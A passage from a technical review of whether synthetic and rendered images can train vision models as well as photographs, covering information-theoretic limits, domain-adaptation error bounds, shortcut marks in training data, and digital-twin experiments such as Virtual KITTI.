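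The theorem still holds if D includes everything that went into the renderer: the 3D models, the scans, the laws of optics, the artists' decisions, and any photographs used as textures. It then shows only that renders contain no more information about the world than people and instruments put into them. It gives no reason to think this is less than a set of photographs would provide. For example, the design file for a steel washer gives its exact dimensions, which may be hard to recover from a thousand photographs of washers on a bench.

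Information theory sets a real but modest limit on what synthetic images can teach. If nobody involved knew that a certain city's buses have a bicycle rack on the front, and nothing in the simulation implies it, the renders will show such a rack only by luck.

Domain randomisation makes this kind of luck more likely. A program that gives every object random colours and patterns has no information about which ones are real, but its designer has supplied the knowledge that an object keeps its identity when its surface changes. Dale and colleagues discuss the similar case of a researcher who rotates training images by 90 degrees and keeps their labels. The rotated image is a fixed function of the original, but the belief that its label should stay the same comes from the researcher. That belief may be right for aerial photographs and wrong for handwritten digits, where turning a 6 upside down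 makes a 9.

### Choosing and checking generated images

Outside knowledge can reach generated images as well. Li and colleagues, who write about language models, call a training process "information-closed" if everything in it comes from the original data and random numbers. It is "information-open" if some further signal K helps to decide which outputs to keep or reward, and if K contains information about X that D does not. In symbols, the condition is I(X;K|D) > 0, and the bound becomes

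I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;K|D)

A person who corrects a prompt or discards faulty images, such as a fish with two heads, adds information from outside the generator. When Sariyildiz and colleagues changed "papillon" to "papillon, toy spaniel", they supplied a fact about ImageNet's labels that could not be inferred from the single word.

An automatic filter, such as the recognition model that He and colleagues used to remove mismatched pictures, can add information about the world if it learned from photographs that the generator never used. If it learned from the same photographs, it can only bring out information they already contained, although this may still be useful.

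Each check can add only a small amount of information. A yes-or-no verdict contains one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. If an inspector accepts 99 images out of 100, each verdict contains about 0.08 bits on average. Ten thousand such verdicts could add at most about 800 bits, so the benefit depends on whether they concern something the model was getting wrong.

The outside signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether replies met a user's requirements. The model had to guess the requirements itself, and each round of training used its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer replies each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the replies had not changed.

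### Losing information without losing accuracy

Even a real loss of information does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose a task has two equally common classes and photographs offer two cues. An object's shape matches its class 90% of the time, and its texture does so 80% of the time. Within each class, errors in the two cues are independent of each other.

Shape and texture indicate the same class in 74% of the photographs, and that class is correct 97% of the time. In the other 26% they conflict, and shape is right in 69% of those cases. The best policy is therefore to follow shape every time, which gives an accuracy of 90% and requires no information about texture.

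Texture does contain information about the class. Shape and texture together have an entropy of 1.83 bits. Once the class is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain in shape and 0.72 in texture. Subtracting both from the total leaves 0.64 bits of information about the class, compared with 0.53 bits from shape alone. The 0.11 bits lost by using only shape would have helped us judge how confident to be, but would never have changed the answer.

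If the reliabilities are the other way round, so that texture is right 90% of the time and shape 80%, losing texture does real damage:

| What the model can use | Shape 90%, texture 80% | Shape 80%, texture 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 0.64 bits, 90% accuracy | 0.64 bits, 90% accuracy |
| Shape only | 0.53 bits, 90% accuracy | 0.28 bits, 80% accuracy |

Both versions start with the same information and the same accuracy. To predict what will happen on photographs, we therefore need to know how much the task depends on texture once shape is available, not just that renders have poor textures.

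Images that contain more information about their labels can make worse training data. In the version where shape is the better cue, if a designer gives every render a texture that always matches its class, each render contains a full bit about its label, compared with 0.64 bits for a photograph. A network that learns to rely on texture will then score 100% on new renders but 80% on photographs. A network trained on plain grey models, which contain only 0.53 bits each, would have to learn shape and would score 90% on photographs.

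### Gains without new information

*Generating Synthetic Genotypes Using Diffusion Models* (Kenneweg, Dandinasivara and colleagues, 2024) gives the plainest statement of the argument's last step, that a classifier trained on synthetic data can be no more accurate than the same classifier trained on the real data from which the synthetic data was derived. The paper adds that this limit no longer applies if the generator has first learned from another dataset. It attributes any other exceptions to random effects or artefacts such as overfitting, which is learning the accidents of a particular training set. But overfitting is common in neural networks, so the exceptions may be common too. Information theory limits what an ideal learner could extract from the data, and actual networks extract much less.

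Kua and Song (2026) tested the closed case directly in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*. They trained each generator from random starting values on only the photographs that the classifier would use, so the generated images could not add information from other photographs. They trained the classifiers on both the photographs and the generated images. One test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent with no generated images and with eight per photograph from the diffusion-type generator that worked best for that network.

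| Network | Photographs only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 66.4 |
| ViT | 58.7 | 73.1 |
| Swin-T | 58.7 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 77.1 |

If accuracy depended only on the information in the training set, none of these networks should have improved. The ResNet-18 result suggests why three of them did. ResNet-18 reached 76.7% from the photographs alone, so they must have contained enough information for that score. ViT, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images and needs more examples, had failed to extract that information. The generated images helped ViT catch up with ResNet-18 but not surpass it.

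More images also meant more training steps, and ordinary augmentation with the same number of steps achieved most of the largest gains. On other datasets, generated images sometimes lowered accuracy. Kua and Song also point out that the generators' design reflects people's assumptions about what images are like. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from those assumptions and how much comes from restating the information in the photographs.

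Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, found a similar effect with microscope images of blood cells. Adding four generated images for each real one raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%. For CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, they estimated that a classifier that starts with 5,000 photographs would need about 6,700 generated images to gain as much as it would from 5,000 more photographs. It is not surprising that more generated images are needed, because real photographs bring new information.

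These results count against a broader claim by Li and colleagues, that synthetic data improve a model only when the process is information-open, meaning that it receives an outside signal. Such a signal is necessary to raise the limit on what a model could learn, but a model far below that limit can improve without one.

### Information that a learner can use

Mutual information does not depend on how hard it is to compute an answer. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. It contains as much Shannon information as the original text, because unlimited computation would recover one from the other, but it is useless to a reader without the key.

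Their alternative, usable information, depends on a set V of prediction methods that the learner is allowed to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here X is the input and Y is the thing to predict. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of log(1/f(y|x)) that any method f in V can reach, where f(y|x) is the probability f gives to the right answer. H_V(Y) is defined the same way, but for methods that ignore the input. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

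Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and is labelled "same" or "different". The pixels determine the label, so they contain one bit of information about it. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the pixel values into a probability, can do no better on average than answering 50:50, so the usable information for that method is zero. If a program adds a third number that is 1 when the pixels match and 0 when they differ, the usable information rises to one bit, while the ordinary mutual information stays the same.

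Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes processing as making existing information easier to use without creating any new information. The inequality still holds for mutual information, the quantity it was proved for, but mutual information does not determine how well a particular network will perform.

The formula measures how well a method predicts a label from an image. The same reasoning applies to predicting the real labelling rule from a whole training set, with the allowed methods limited to a particular network and training procedure. Photographs may contain the rule in a form that this network cannot extract, and synthetic images computed from them may make it easier to extract, as seems to have happened with ViT.

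Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and try to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. They look for the program P, among those that run within a time limit T, that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The second term is the part of the data that still looks random. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure in the data that is visible within the time limit. For a neural network, a rough estimate is the area between its loss curve during training and its final loss.

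They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random cells. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules take only a line to write down and none can increase the Shannon information in the starting row, yet rule 54 produced a great deal for a model to learn.

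Finzi and colleagues give the game-playing program AlphaZero as a larger example. It reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, but working that out took an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, in rendering, the shape of a glass and the laws of optics determine the bright curves that sunlight casts through it onto a table. A sufficiently detailed simulation can show those curves to a network even if nobody has modelled or photographed them.

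Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that data with high epiplexity is not necessarily useful for a given task. A network could learn a great deal of structure from rendered images of intricate wallpaper, for example, without getting better at recognising buses.

### Which claims the argument reaches

The data processing inequality does not prove the strongest claim in dispute, that no synthetic data can ever suffice. For rendered images, it sets no limit in terms of photographs. If a generator learned only from photographs, with no outside help, its images can carry no more information about the world than those photographs do. This limit does not rule out a model trained on the generated images matching one trained on the photographs, and a particular task may require much less than that.

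Finzi and colleagues counter that if a large enough computer could in principle simulate the processes that produce natural data, synthetic data could have replaced all of it. This does not help anyone build such a simulator, but it means that anyone trying to prove such replacement impossible would have to identify something about the world that no simulation could include.

The inequality also doesn't settle whether synthetic images can match photographs one for one. A thousand generated images are limited by the information in the entire collection behind them, which may be billions of photographs, not by the information in any thousand of those photographs. In principle, a small set of generated images could summarise the collection and teach more than an equally small set of photographs. Experiments with a retrieval baseline are needed to show whether today's generators come anywhere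 near this.

Experiments are also needed to establish whether a sufficient synthetic dataset exists for a given task, and whether the synthetic data commonly used today are sufficient. The inequality need not discourage someone with a few hundred photographs and access to a public generator, because the generator learned from far more images than that person has.

The argument does rule out learning something that never entered the process. If a company designed a new valve last month, a generator trained on last year's photographs cannot teach a model what it looks like, however many pictures it produces. The manufacturer could still render the valve from its design file. A generator that has learned a subject poorly can have a similar effect in practice. When Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate microscope images of particular blood cells, the results looked very different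 from real cells.

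## What learning theory requires of synthetic data

Information theory limits what an ideal learner could extract from synthetic images. Learning theory addresses the more practical question of how badly a classifier that scores well on new synthetic images could still do on photographs. Without further assumptions, the classifier could get every photograph wrong. The useful results therefore give conditions under which a low error on synthetic images implies a low error on real ones.

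### A bound with three terms

The best-known condition comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all parameter settings of one network. As before, P is the distribution of real images and Q that of synthetic ones. For a task with two classes, every classifier h in H satisfies

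err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + ½d + λ

The first term, err_Q(h), is the error of h on synthetic images, which a same-source test estimates.

The divergence d measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers in H can change from synthetic images to real ones. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of synthetic images and some fraction of real ones, and half of d is the largest difference between these fractions across all pairs in H. If two classifiers give identical answers on every synthetic image but different answers on 25% of real ones, ½d is at least 0.25.

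The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error (synthetic plus real) that any single classifier in H can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in H handles both kinds of image well, and choosing one by its score on renders is unlikely to help with photographs.

If a classifier gets 2% of new renders wrong, ½d is 25% and λ is 3%, then it gets at most 30% of photographs wrong.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. Wherever h gets a photograph wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The real error of h is therefore at most the real error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on photographs. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on synthetic images plus ½d. On synthetic images they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their synthetic errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

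We can estimate d without labelling any photographs by training a separator, a program that tells renders from photographs. If the best separator of the permitted kind mistakes 10% of renders for photographs and 10% of photographs for renders, ½d is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. The bound then allows an error above 80% on real photographs, so even a separator with these error rates makes the bound useless as a guarantee. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual error may be far lower.

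Estimating λ requires labelled photographs. People usually assume it is small, because a person can recognise a bus in both a render and a photograph. That shows some rule works well on both kinds of image, but a particular network may be unable to represent it.

Labelled photographs also reduce the dependence on both terms. Ben-David and colleagues consider training that weights the error on photographs by α and the error on synthetic images by 1 − α. The weighted error differs from the real error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ).

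### Why a shared labelling rule is not enough

The labels on synthetic images teach nothing false if an image with given pixels has the same probability of being a cat whether a camera or a computer made it. This is called the covariate shift assumption. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that the assumption is not enough to ensure that a model learns to recognise real photographs, even in combination with a small divergence or with a small λ. The result applies to every learning method that has no labelled real images.

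Only the divergence is large in the example from the discussion of information, where cats are drawn as red squares and dogs as blue ones. A single classifier could label every image correctly by using colour for squares and shape for real animals, so λ can be zero. But a classifier trained only on the squares may give real animals any label.

For the opposite case, suppose images are marks on a ruler. The synthetic images are cats at even-numbered marks, and the real ones are dogs at odd-numbered marks. A single rule ("even is cat, odd is dog") labels both sets correctly. But let H contain only classifiers that cut the ruler at one point and call one side cat and the other dog. These classifiers can barely distinguish even marks from odd ones, so the divergence is tiny. A learner that sees only the synthetic marks will call everything a cat and get every real image wrong. The bound allows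 for this failure through λ, which is large because no single cut works for both sets.

A common remedy is to give more weight to the training images that look most like the real ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that this isn't reliable either. Some pairs of tasks look identical from the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other.

### When synthetic images cover everything real

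Odunlami and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to synthetic training data. They also study tasks with two classes and assume throughout that synthetic and real images share a labelling rule.

Their positive result requires every kind of real image to appear in the synthetic data as well, and not to be too much rarer there. The density ratio at an image x is how many times more common x is among real images than among synthetic ones, and M is the largest value of this ratio. If buses with bicycle racks make up 1% of photographs and 0.1% of renders, the ratio for them is 10. If the renders include no such buses, the ratio is infinite.

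A finite M limits the damage directly. Any group of images that makes up a share s of the synthetic data makes up at most M·s of the real data. This includes the group that a classifier gets wrong, so

err_P(h) ≤ M · err_Q(h)

With M = 10, a classifier with a synthetic error of 0.5% has a real error of at most 5%.

The theorem combines this with the usual analysis of learning from n examples. With high probability, the trained network's real error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

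√(M(ε + r_n))

where r_n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term ε reflects how far even the best available network is from the true label probabilities, and more images do not reduce it. Apart from the factor √M, this is the rate at which the network would learn from real images. The factor can still be expensive. If ε is negligible, raising M from 1 to 10 means that it takes 100 times as many images to keep the bound where it was. That is a property of the bound, and the actual cost may be smaller.

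Odunlami and colleagues tested this on points in a plane. Their "synthetic" points filled a disk, and their "real" points lay in a ring inside it. They trained small networks on one set or the other, 100 times each, and tested them all on points from the ring. Error fell at a similar rate for both. When there were few points, error varied much more among networks trained on the disk, because the number of points that landed in the ring was partly luck. They therefore recommend using more synthetic images, by a wide margin, than one would use if the images were real.

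### When part of reality is missing

The guarantee fails as soon as some real images lie outside the synthetic distribution. Suppose we reverse the best possible classifier's answers on exactly those images. Its synthetic error stays the same, because none of them are synthetic, but it now misclassifies all of them. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network can imitate this reversed classifier as closely as we like. If 20% of real images are missing from the synthetic distribution and the labels are otherwise unambiguous, the network's real error will be about 20%. If the two distributions do not overlap, its real error can approach 100%.

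Testing on synthetic images cannot reveal the reversal, no matter how many there are, because the two classifiers give the same answers on all of them. They therefore have the same accuracy, the same confusion between classes and the same score on any other measure of those answers.

It doesn't help either if the distributions are close together. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance we would have to move the images in one to turn it into the other. Suppose a program copies photographs and sets the last binary digit of 200 chosen pixels to zero. Each of those pixels changes by at most one brightness level out of 256, so the Wasserstein distance is tiny and the copies look identical to the originals. Yet if those digits are effectively random in an ordinary photograph, the chance that all 200 are zero is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Nearly all photographs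 therefore lie outside the distribution of the copies, and the theorem still applies.

Testing on real photographs exposes a reversed classifier. With 1,000 labelled photographs drawn at random from P, the measured error is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true error 95% of the time. This holds for any classifier, no matter how its training images were made.

The theorem proves that bad classifiers exist, but not that training will find one. To see what training typically does, Odunlami and colleagues started with identical disks of synthetic and real points, each half one class and half the other, then moved the synthetic disk away. When it moved across the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training data and the error rose steeply to the level of guessing. At an intermediate shift of 0.225, runs ranged from the best possible error to guessing. When the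 disk moved along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data, and the networks typically did much better than chance even after the disks no longer overlapped, though runs still varied widely. Success depended on where the missing region lay relative to the boundary, which we don't know for photographs.

### What smoothness restores

The reversed classifier has to change its answer abruptly between a synthetic image and an almost identical photograph. We can rule out this classifier by limiting how fast a classifier's output may change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance between two images.

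Odunlami and colleagues apply this to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the first class. The log-odds are positive where the first class is more likely and negative where the second is. Let f be the network's log-odds, with constant L_f, and let f* be the true log-odds, with constant L*. Around every synthetic image x whose more likely class the network predicts, draw a ball of radius

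r(x) = min(|f(x)| / L_f, |f*(x)| / L*)

Neither function can reach zero inside the ball, so neither function's answer can change there. The two agree at the centre, so they agree throughout the ball. The network's error on real images therefore exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the share of real images that lie outside all the balls.

For example, suppose the network's log-odds for an image are 4, which means it is 98% confident, and L_f is 2. The network's answer cannot change within a distance of 2 from the image. If the true log-odds are 3 and L* is 1, the correct answer cannot change within a distance of 3. The ball's radius is the smaller of these two distances, 2.

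Synthetic images therefore only have to come close enough to the real ones, not include them. The 200 marked pixels are no longer a problem if the balls are big enough to contain such small changes. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measure coverage in a similar way, as the share of real images with a synthetic neighbour, but they use distances between a network's features.

A smoothness condition also makes Wasserstein distance useful again. In another version of the theorem, the excess error is at most a constant times √(ε + r_n + L·W), where W is the Wasserstein distance and L combines the smoothness of the network and of the true labels. Making the network smoother reduces L but raises ε, because a very smooth network may not follow the real boundary between classes.

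For photographs, these results help explain how transfer can work, but nobody can calculate the guarantees because f* and L* are unknown for real images. Ordinary networks are also far from smooth, and researchers can often make one misclassify a photograph by changing it imperceptibly. The balls around its training images may therefore be too small to contain any photograph. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how similar two images are, since moving a bus slightly to the left can change thousands of pixel values.

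### Recreating 10,400 photographs

Odunlami and colleagues then turned to realistic images. They took all 1,300 training photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes (four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear). A vision-language model wrote a caption for each photograph, and image generators used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated all 10,400 photographs. HunyuanImage 3.0 was slower and recreated 1,000. Together, the four generators made 32,200 images. Because each image was generated from a photograph's caption, the real and generated sets showed roughly the same things.

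The first experiment tested whether a classifier could tell the generated images from the photographs. The classifier used V-JEPA, a large network whose training data did not include ImageNet. It separated the two sets almost perfectly for all four generators, even though many generated images look like photographs to a person. Odunlami and colleagues conclude that real and generated images probably have mostly separate distributions, which is the case where learning theory gives no guarantees.

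In the second experiment, they built a classifier of the worst kind by training it on generated images with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. It misclassified 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of photographs. Anyone choosing between models by their scores on generated images would have considered it a good choice.

What this result mainly adds to the first is confirmation that one network can do both jobs. Given a good classifier for cats and bears and a good separator, we can already make a reversed classifier by running the classifier and switching its answer whenever the separator detects a photograph. The network needed thousands of deliberately mislabelled photographs to learn to do both, and the paper describes such a network as very unlikely to arise in normal training.

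The third experiment is the most informative about ordinary practice. It trained 90 networks from random starting values on generated images alone. The networks came from 14 architecture families, from plain multilayer networks to ResNets and vision transformers, with randomly chosen depths, widths and other settings. For each generator, the networks' errors on new generated images were strongly correlated with their errors on photographs. The squared correlation, r², was highest for Qwen-Image, at 0.92, which means that a linear fit to the errors on generated images accounts for 92% of the variation in the errors on photographs.

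Odunlami and colleagues attribute this to the networks' inductive biases, the tendencies in their design and training that make them more likely to learn some rules than others. The theorem doesn't constrain a network's behaviour where there are no synthetic images, but actual networks seem to keep applying much the same rule there, and nobody can yet fully explain why.

A strong correlation does not guarantee accuracy. If every network's real error were exactly 30 points higher than its synthetic error, r² would be 1, but all of them might still be useless. The 90 designs also probably include some that recognise all images poorly, and these can produce a strong correlation even if the ranking among the best is unreliable. A synthetic score may also be a better guide when the content gap is small. The generators here had copied the content of the photographs, caption by caption. Without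 that matching, in Tang and Jia's renders, the network with the best synthetic score did worst on photographs when trained without augmentation.

### Images that differ only by a mark

The network that separates synthetic images from real ones almost perfectly suggests an argument against synthetic data in general. If a network can always tell the two apart, their distributions hardly overlap. Without overlap, there is no guarantee that a model trained on one will work on the other. On this argument, synthetic images are insufficient.

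The first two steps are reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from them, and the copied photographs with 200 marked pixels are a counterexample. A program that checks those pixels can separate the copies from ordinary photographs almost without error, so the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is useless if H can express that check. A reversed classifier exists too. But the copies keep every visible detail of the originals and have the correct labels, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on them to do noticeably worse than one trained on the originals. The argument would also wrongly count against training on one collection of real photographs and testing on another, because networks can tell such collections apart.

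The mark matters only if it helps to predict the label. A mark that appears on every training image does not help, because it is the same for cats and dogs. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) point out in *Radioactive data* that training ignores ordinary watermarks for this reason. To detect whether someone had trained a network on their images, they had to design marks, different for each class, that would leave a trace in the network. When 1% of ImageNet's training images carried these invisible marks, a ResNet-18's accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points.

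That is only weak evidence about a dataset in which every image is marked. A conspicuous mark could do harm even if it were the same for every class. If every training image had a thick white border, a network might use it as a constant when calculating its scores, and those scores would shift on images without the border.

Marks that are linked to the label can prevent a model from learning to recognise the objects. In *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), Huang, Ma and colleagues added faint noise to the CIFAR-10 training photographs, using one pattern for each class. The noise changed no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255, so people could not see it. A ResNet-18 trained on the original photographs scored 94.95% on clean test images, while one trained on the altered photographs scored 16.42% because it had learned to recognise the noise instead of the objects. The score was still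 only 19.93% when each image had its own pattern, calculated to make that image's label easy to predict. Random noise that differed from image to image did no such damage. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) found that altering even a single pixel can mislead a network in the same way.

Both kinds of dataset are easy to separate from clean photographs, so we can't use a separator's accuracy to distinguish the kind that should train a good model from the kind that trains a useless one. Synthetic images could resemble either kind. A generator might leave the same faint trace in every image, or a render library might take all its buses from one artist, whose materials then become a shortcut to the label.

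A separator may be responding to file compression or image size rather than to how the images were made. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a large collection of real and generated images, had partly learned differences in these two properties. Removing those differences improved two detectors by more than 11 points on images from unfamiliar generators. Some difference between real and generated images does remain. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) compressed all the images in the same way and measured how often a detector rated a generated image as more likely to be fake than a real one. One detector did so 98% of the time for the generator GLIDE and 80% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

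### A better question than whether images differ

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones by training new classifiers to agree with the original on its training data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new images. If they disagree with it more often on the new images than on held-out images from the training distribution, the training data did not determine the correct labels for the new images, and the original may be wrong about them.

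Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn a similar idea into a bound. They train a "critic" g that agrees with the classifier h on training-type images and disagrees with it on unlabelled real ones. Apart from an allowance for the limited number of images, the bound is

err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + (disagreement of h and g on P − disagreement of h and g on Q)

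If g were the true labelling rule, the two sides would be equal. The bound therefore holds whenever that rule is no worse for h than the critic is. It can be much tighter than the older bound because it concerns only the classifier we have, not every pair in H.

The critic has to be simple, or it could use an invisible mark to contradict h on every photograph. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict it to linear functions of the classifier's features or outputs. If the classifier has discarded the mark, the critic can't use it. Rosenfeld and Garg think it reasonable to expect the true labelling to be simple in this sense, since nobody chose it to defeat the classifier.

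They tested the bound on eleven sets of image benchmarks, including VisDA's renders and photographs. With critics that used the classifier's outputs, it held in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true error by 15 points on average. It held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to give the two kinds of image indistinguishable features, because that training hides the disagreements that the critic is meant to detect. The method needs real images but no labels for them, so someone with plenty of unlabelled photographs could use it as a warning of high error. It can't replace a labelled test, since its central assumption may fail.

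### When the label is wrong

All the theorems of Odunlami and colleagues depend on synthetic and real images sharing the same labelling rule, a condition that fails when the generator draws the wrong object. Another bound by Ben-David and colleagues accounts for this with a separate term, the average difference between the two labelling rules.

Suppose we ask a generator for 1,000 toy spaniels and 1,000 butterflies, and it produces butterflies for 100 of the spaniel prompts. The dataset then contains 1,100 butterflies, of which 9% are labelled "spaniel". Averaged over all 2,000 images, the labelling rules differ by 5%. These errors need not do lasting harm, because the best answer for a picture of a butterfly is still "butterfly", and a learner with enough images will find it. If most pictures of some kind had the wrong label, the best classifier for the synthetic data would give the wrong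 answer for them, and more images would only reinforce the error.

Sariyildiz and colleagues ran into the extreme case with the prompt "papillon", which was meant to produce pictures of a dog breed. If every "papillon" picture shows a butterfly and the only other class is tigers, a network can score 100% on new synthetic images by telling butterflies from tigers, without any pictures of the dog in its training data. The same-source test doesn't reveal the problem because its pictures have the same wrong labels.

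A renderer takes its labels from the scene, so it can't make this mistake, but its labelling rule can still differ from the one used for photographs. It can label a car with only three pixels visible behind a lorry, while a human annotator would leave the car out. It can also trace every leaf on a tree, while an annotator would draw one rough outline around the whole tree. A detector that learned the renderer's rule perfectly would then lose marks on the real test for objects it had found correctly.

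## Which differences between renders and photographs matter

Besides their labels, renders and photographs can differ in lighting, materials, camera and choice of objects. A renderer lets an experimenter change one of these and leave the rest alone. Tang and Jia did this when they fixed the camera or the surface material, but they tested on renders. To find out which differences reduce accuracy on photographs, we have to change one property of the training images and then test the model on photographs.

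### Copies of real streets

A digital twin is a rendered copy of the scenes in a set of photographs. If it reproduced their content perfectly, there would be no content gap, so any difference between a model trained on the twin and one trained on the photographs would have to come from how things look.

*Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (Gaidon, Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early set of twins called Virtual KITTI. It copies five videos from KITTI, a collection filmed from a car in Karlsruhe. KITTI includes the camera's path and the position of each labelled car, so the team could put 3D car models in the same places and move a virtual camera along the same route. They placed trees, buildings and side roads by hand, and adjusted the sun until the brightness and shadows looked right. Each world took about one person-day to build.

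The team first ran two trackers, both trained on real images, on the real videos and their clones. A tracker follows each car from frame to frame. Its usual score, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), starts at 100% and falls with every missed car, false alarm and confused identity. One tracker scored 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on the clones, and the other scored 85.9% and 86.0%. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the team had chosen the trackers' settings partly to make the two scores agree.

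The clones were worse training data than the original videos. The team trained on either the five clones or the five originals, then tested on seven other KITTI videos. With the first tracker, training on the clones scored 64.3% and training on the originals scored 71.9%. With the second, the scores were 63.7% and 78.1%. Training on the clones first and then the originals scored highest with both trackers, at 76.7% with the first and 78.7% with the second.

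Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, rendered the same five worlds again with better lighting, materials and post-processing, but left the geometry and all the movements unchanged. They then repeated the training experiment with a newer detector already trained on ImageNet's photographs.

| Training images | MOTA (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 83.9 | 88.3 | 98.3 |
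| Old clones | 60.6 | 64.3 | 98.9 |
| New clones | 71.5 | 75.1 | 99.8 |

Better rendering recovered 10.9 of the 23.3 points that separated the old clones from the real videos. Both sets of clones had the same scene layouts, so appearance must account for at least that much of the gap. The clones in both sets lost points almost entirely in recall (the share of cars found) rather than precision (the share of detections that were correct).

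We can't attribute the remaining 12.4 points to appearance as well. The hand-placed background only roughly matches the real one, and the cars are stock models. KITTI's annotators tended to draw boxes slightly larger than the cars, while the renderer's boxes fit exactly. The real training videos also came from the same collection as the test videos, an advantage that photographs from another city would not have had.

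A twin narrows the content gap but doesn't necessarily close it. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) is a recent example that uses laser scans of road junctions and streets instead of photographs. The twins had no walking pedestrians, and their frames contained about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the test frames. Their objects were too small and had tighter bounding boxes than the real annotations. One twin was also misaligned with the real sensor. Correcting the twins produced most of the achievable improvement.

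Newer digital twins copy more of the scene. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with mapped roads, buildings and terrain from two urban districts in South Korea. They replaced each labelled vehicle with the library model closest in size and appearance, and estimated where the sensors were mounted on the recording car. *RenderBench* (2026) provides 1,496 matched pairs of real and rendered frames from 12 reconstructed scenes, for testing programs that make renders look real.

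The content of the images can also affect which training set works better. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compared rendered driving datasets as training data for labelling every pixel of a street scene. On Cityscapes, which was filmed mostly in German cities, models trained on its own renders did clearly better than models trained on frames from *Grand Theft Auto V*. On BDD100K, filmed in the United States, the models trained on the game frames did better. This is probably because the game is set in an American city, although the two real collections also used different cameras.

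*Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) changed appearance and content in separate experiments, using rendered scenes for both training and testing. The task was to list the relations between objects. When only the textures differed between training and test scenes, recall fell from 84.6% to 62.5%, and training the network to ignore the difference in appearance raised it to 82.1%. When the materials matched but the objects and their arrangement differed, recall was 46.8%. Rearranging the training scenes to resemble the test scenes raised it only to 53.9% and could not remove the difference in the objects themselves.

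### Realism and variety

Domain randomisation, which Tobin and colleagues had used for their robot, was an early challenge to the idea, which *Virtual KITTI 2* might suggest, that the way to improve training data is to keep making renders more realistic. Tremblay and colleagues extended the method to object detection in 2018. Deliberately unrealistic renders combined with a modest number of real images did better than photorealistic renders alone, according to the summary of their result in *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues, 2026).

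Later work has mostly supported variety. Hofmeijer and colleagues' review cites several studies in which adding variation improved performance on real images more than adding realism did. The experiment with factory parts, where random materials beat hand-matched ones, is clear evidence because the two recipes differed only in their materials.

These results are compatible with *Virtual KITTI 2*. Even a carefully matched material is slightly wrong, and a network that never sees any other material can learn to depend on the error. Random materials prevent this. Cabon and colleagues instead replaced one fixed look with another that was closer to the photographs. Neither experiment tested rendering many different looks that are all realistic.

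Synthetic images may also vary too little in fine detail. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a method called PASTA, which treats an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It randomly changes the patterns' strength but not their positions, so objects keep their outlines. Detectors trained on the altered images did significantly better on real ones. Since the content stays the same, this tests the effect of appearance.

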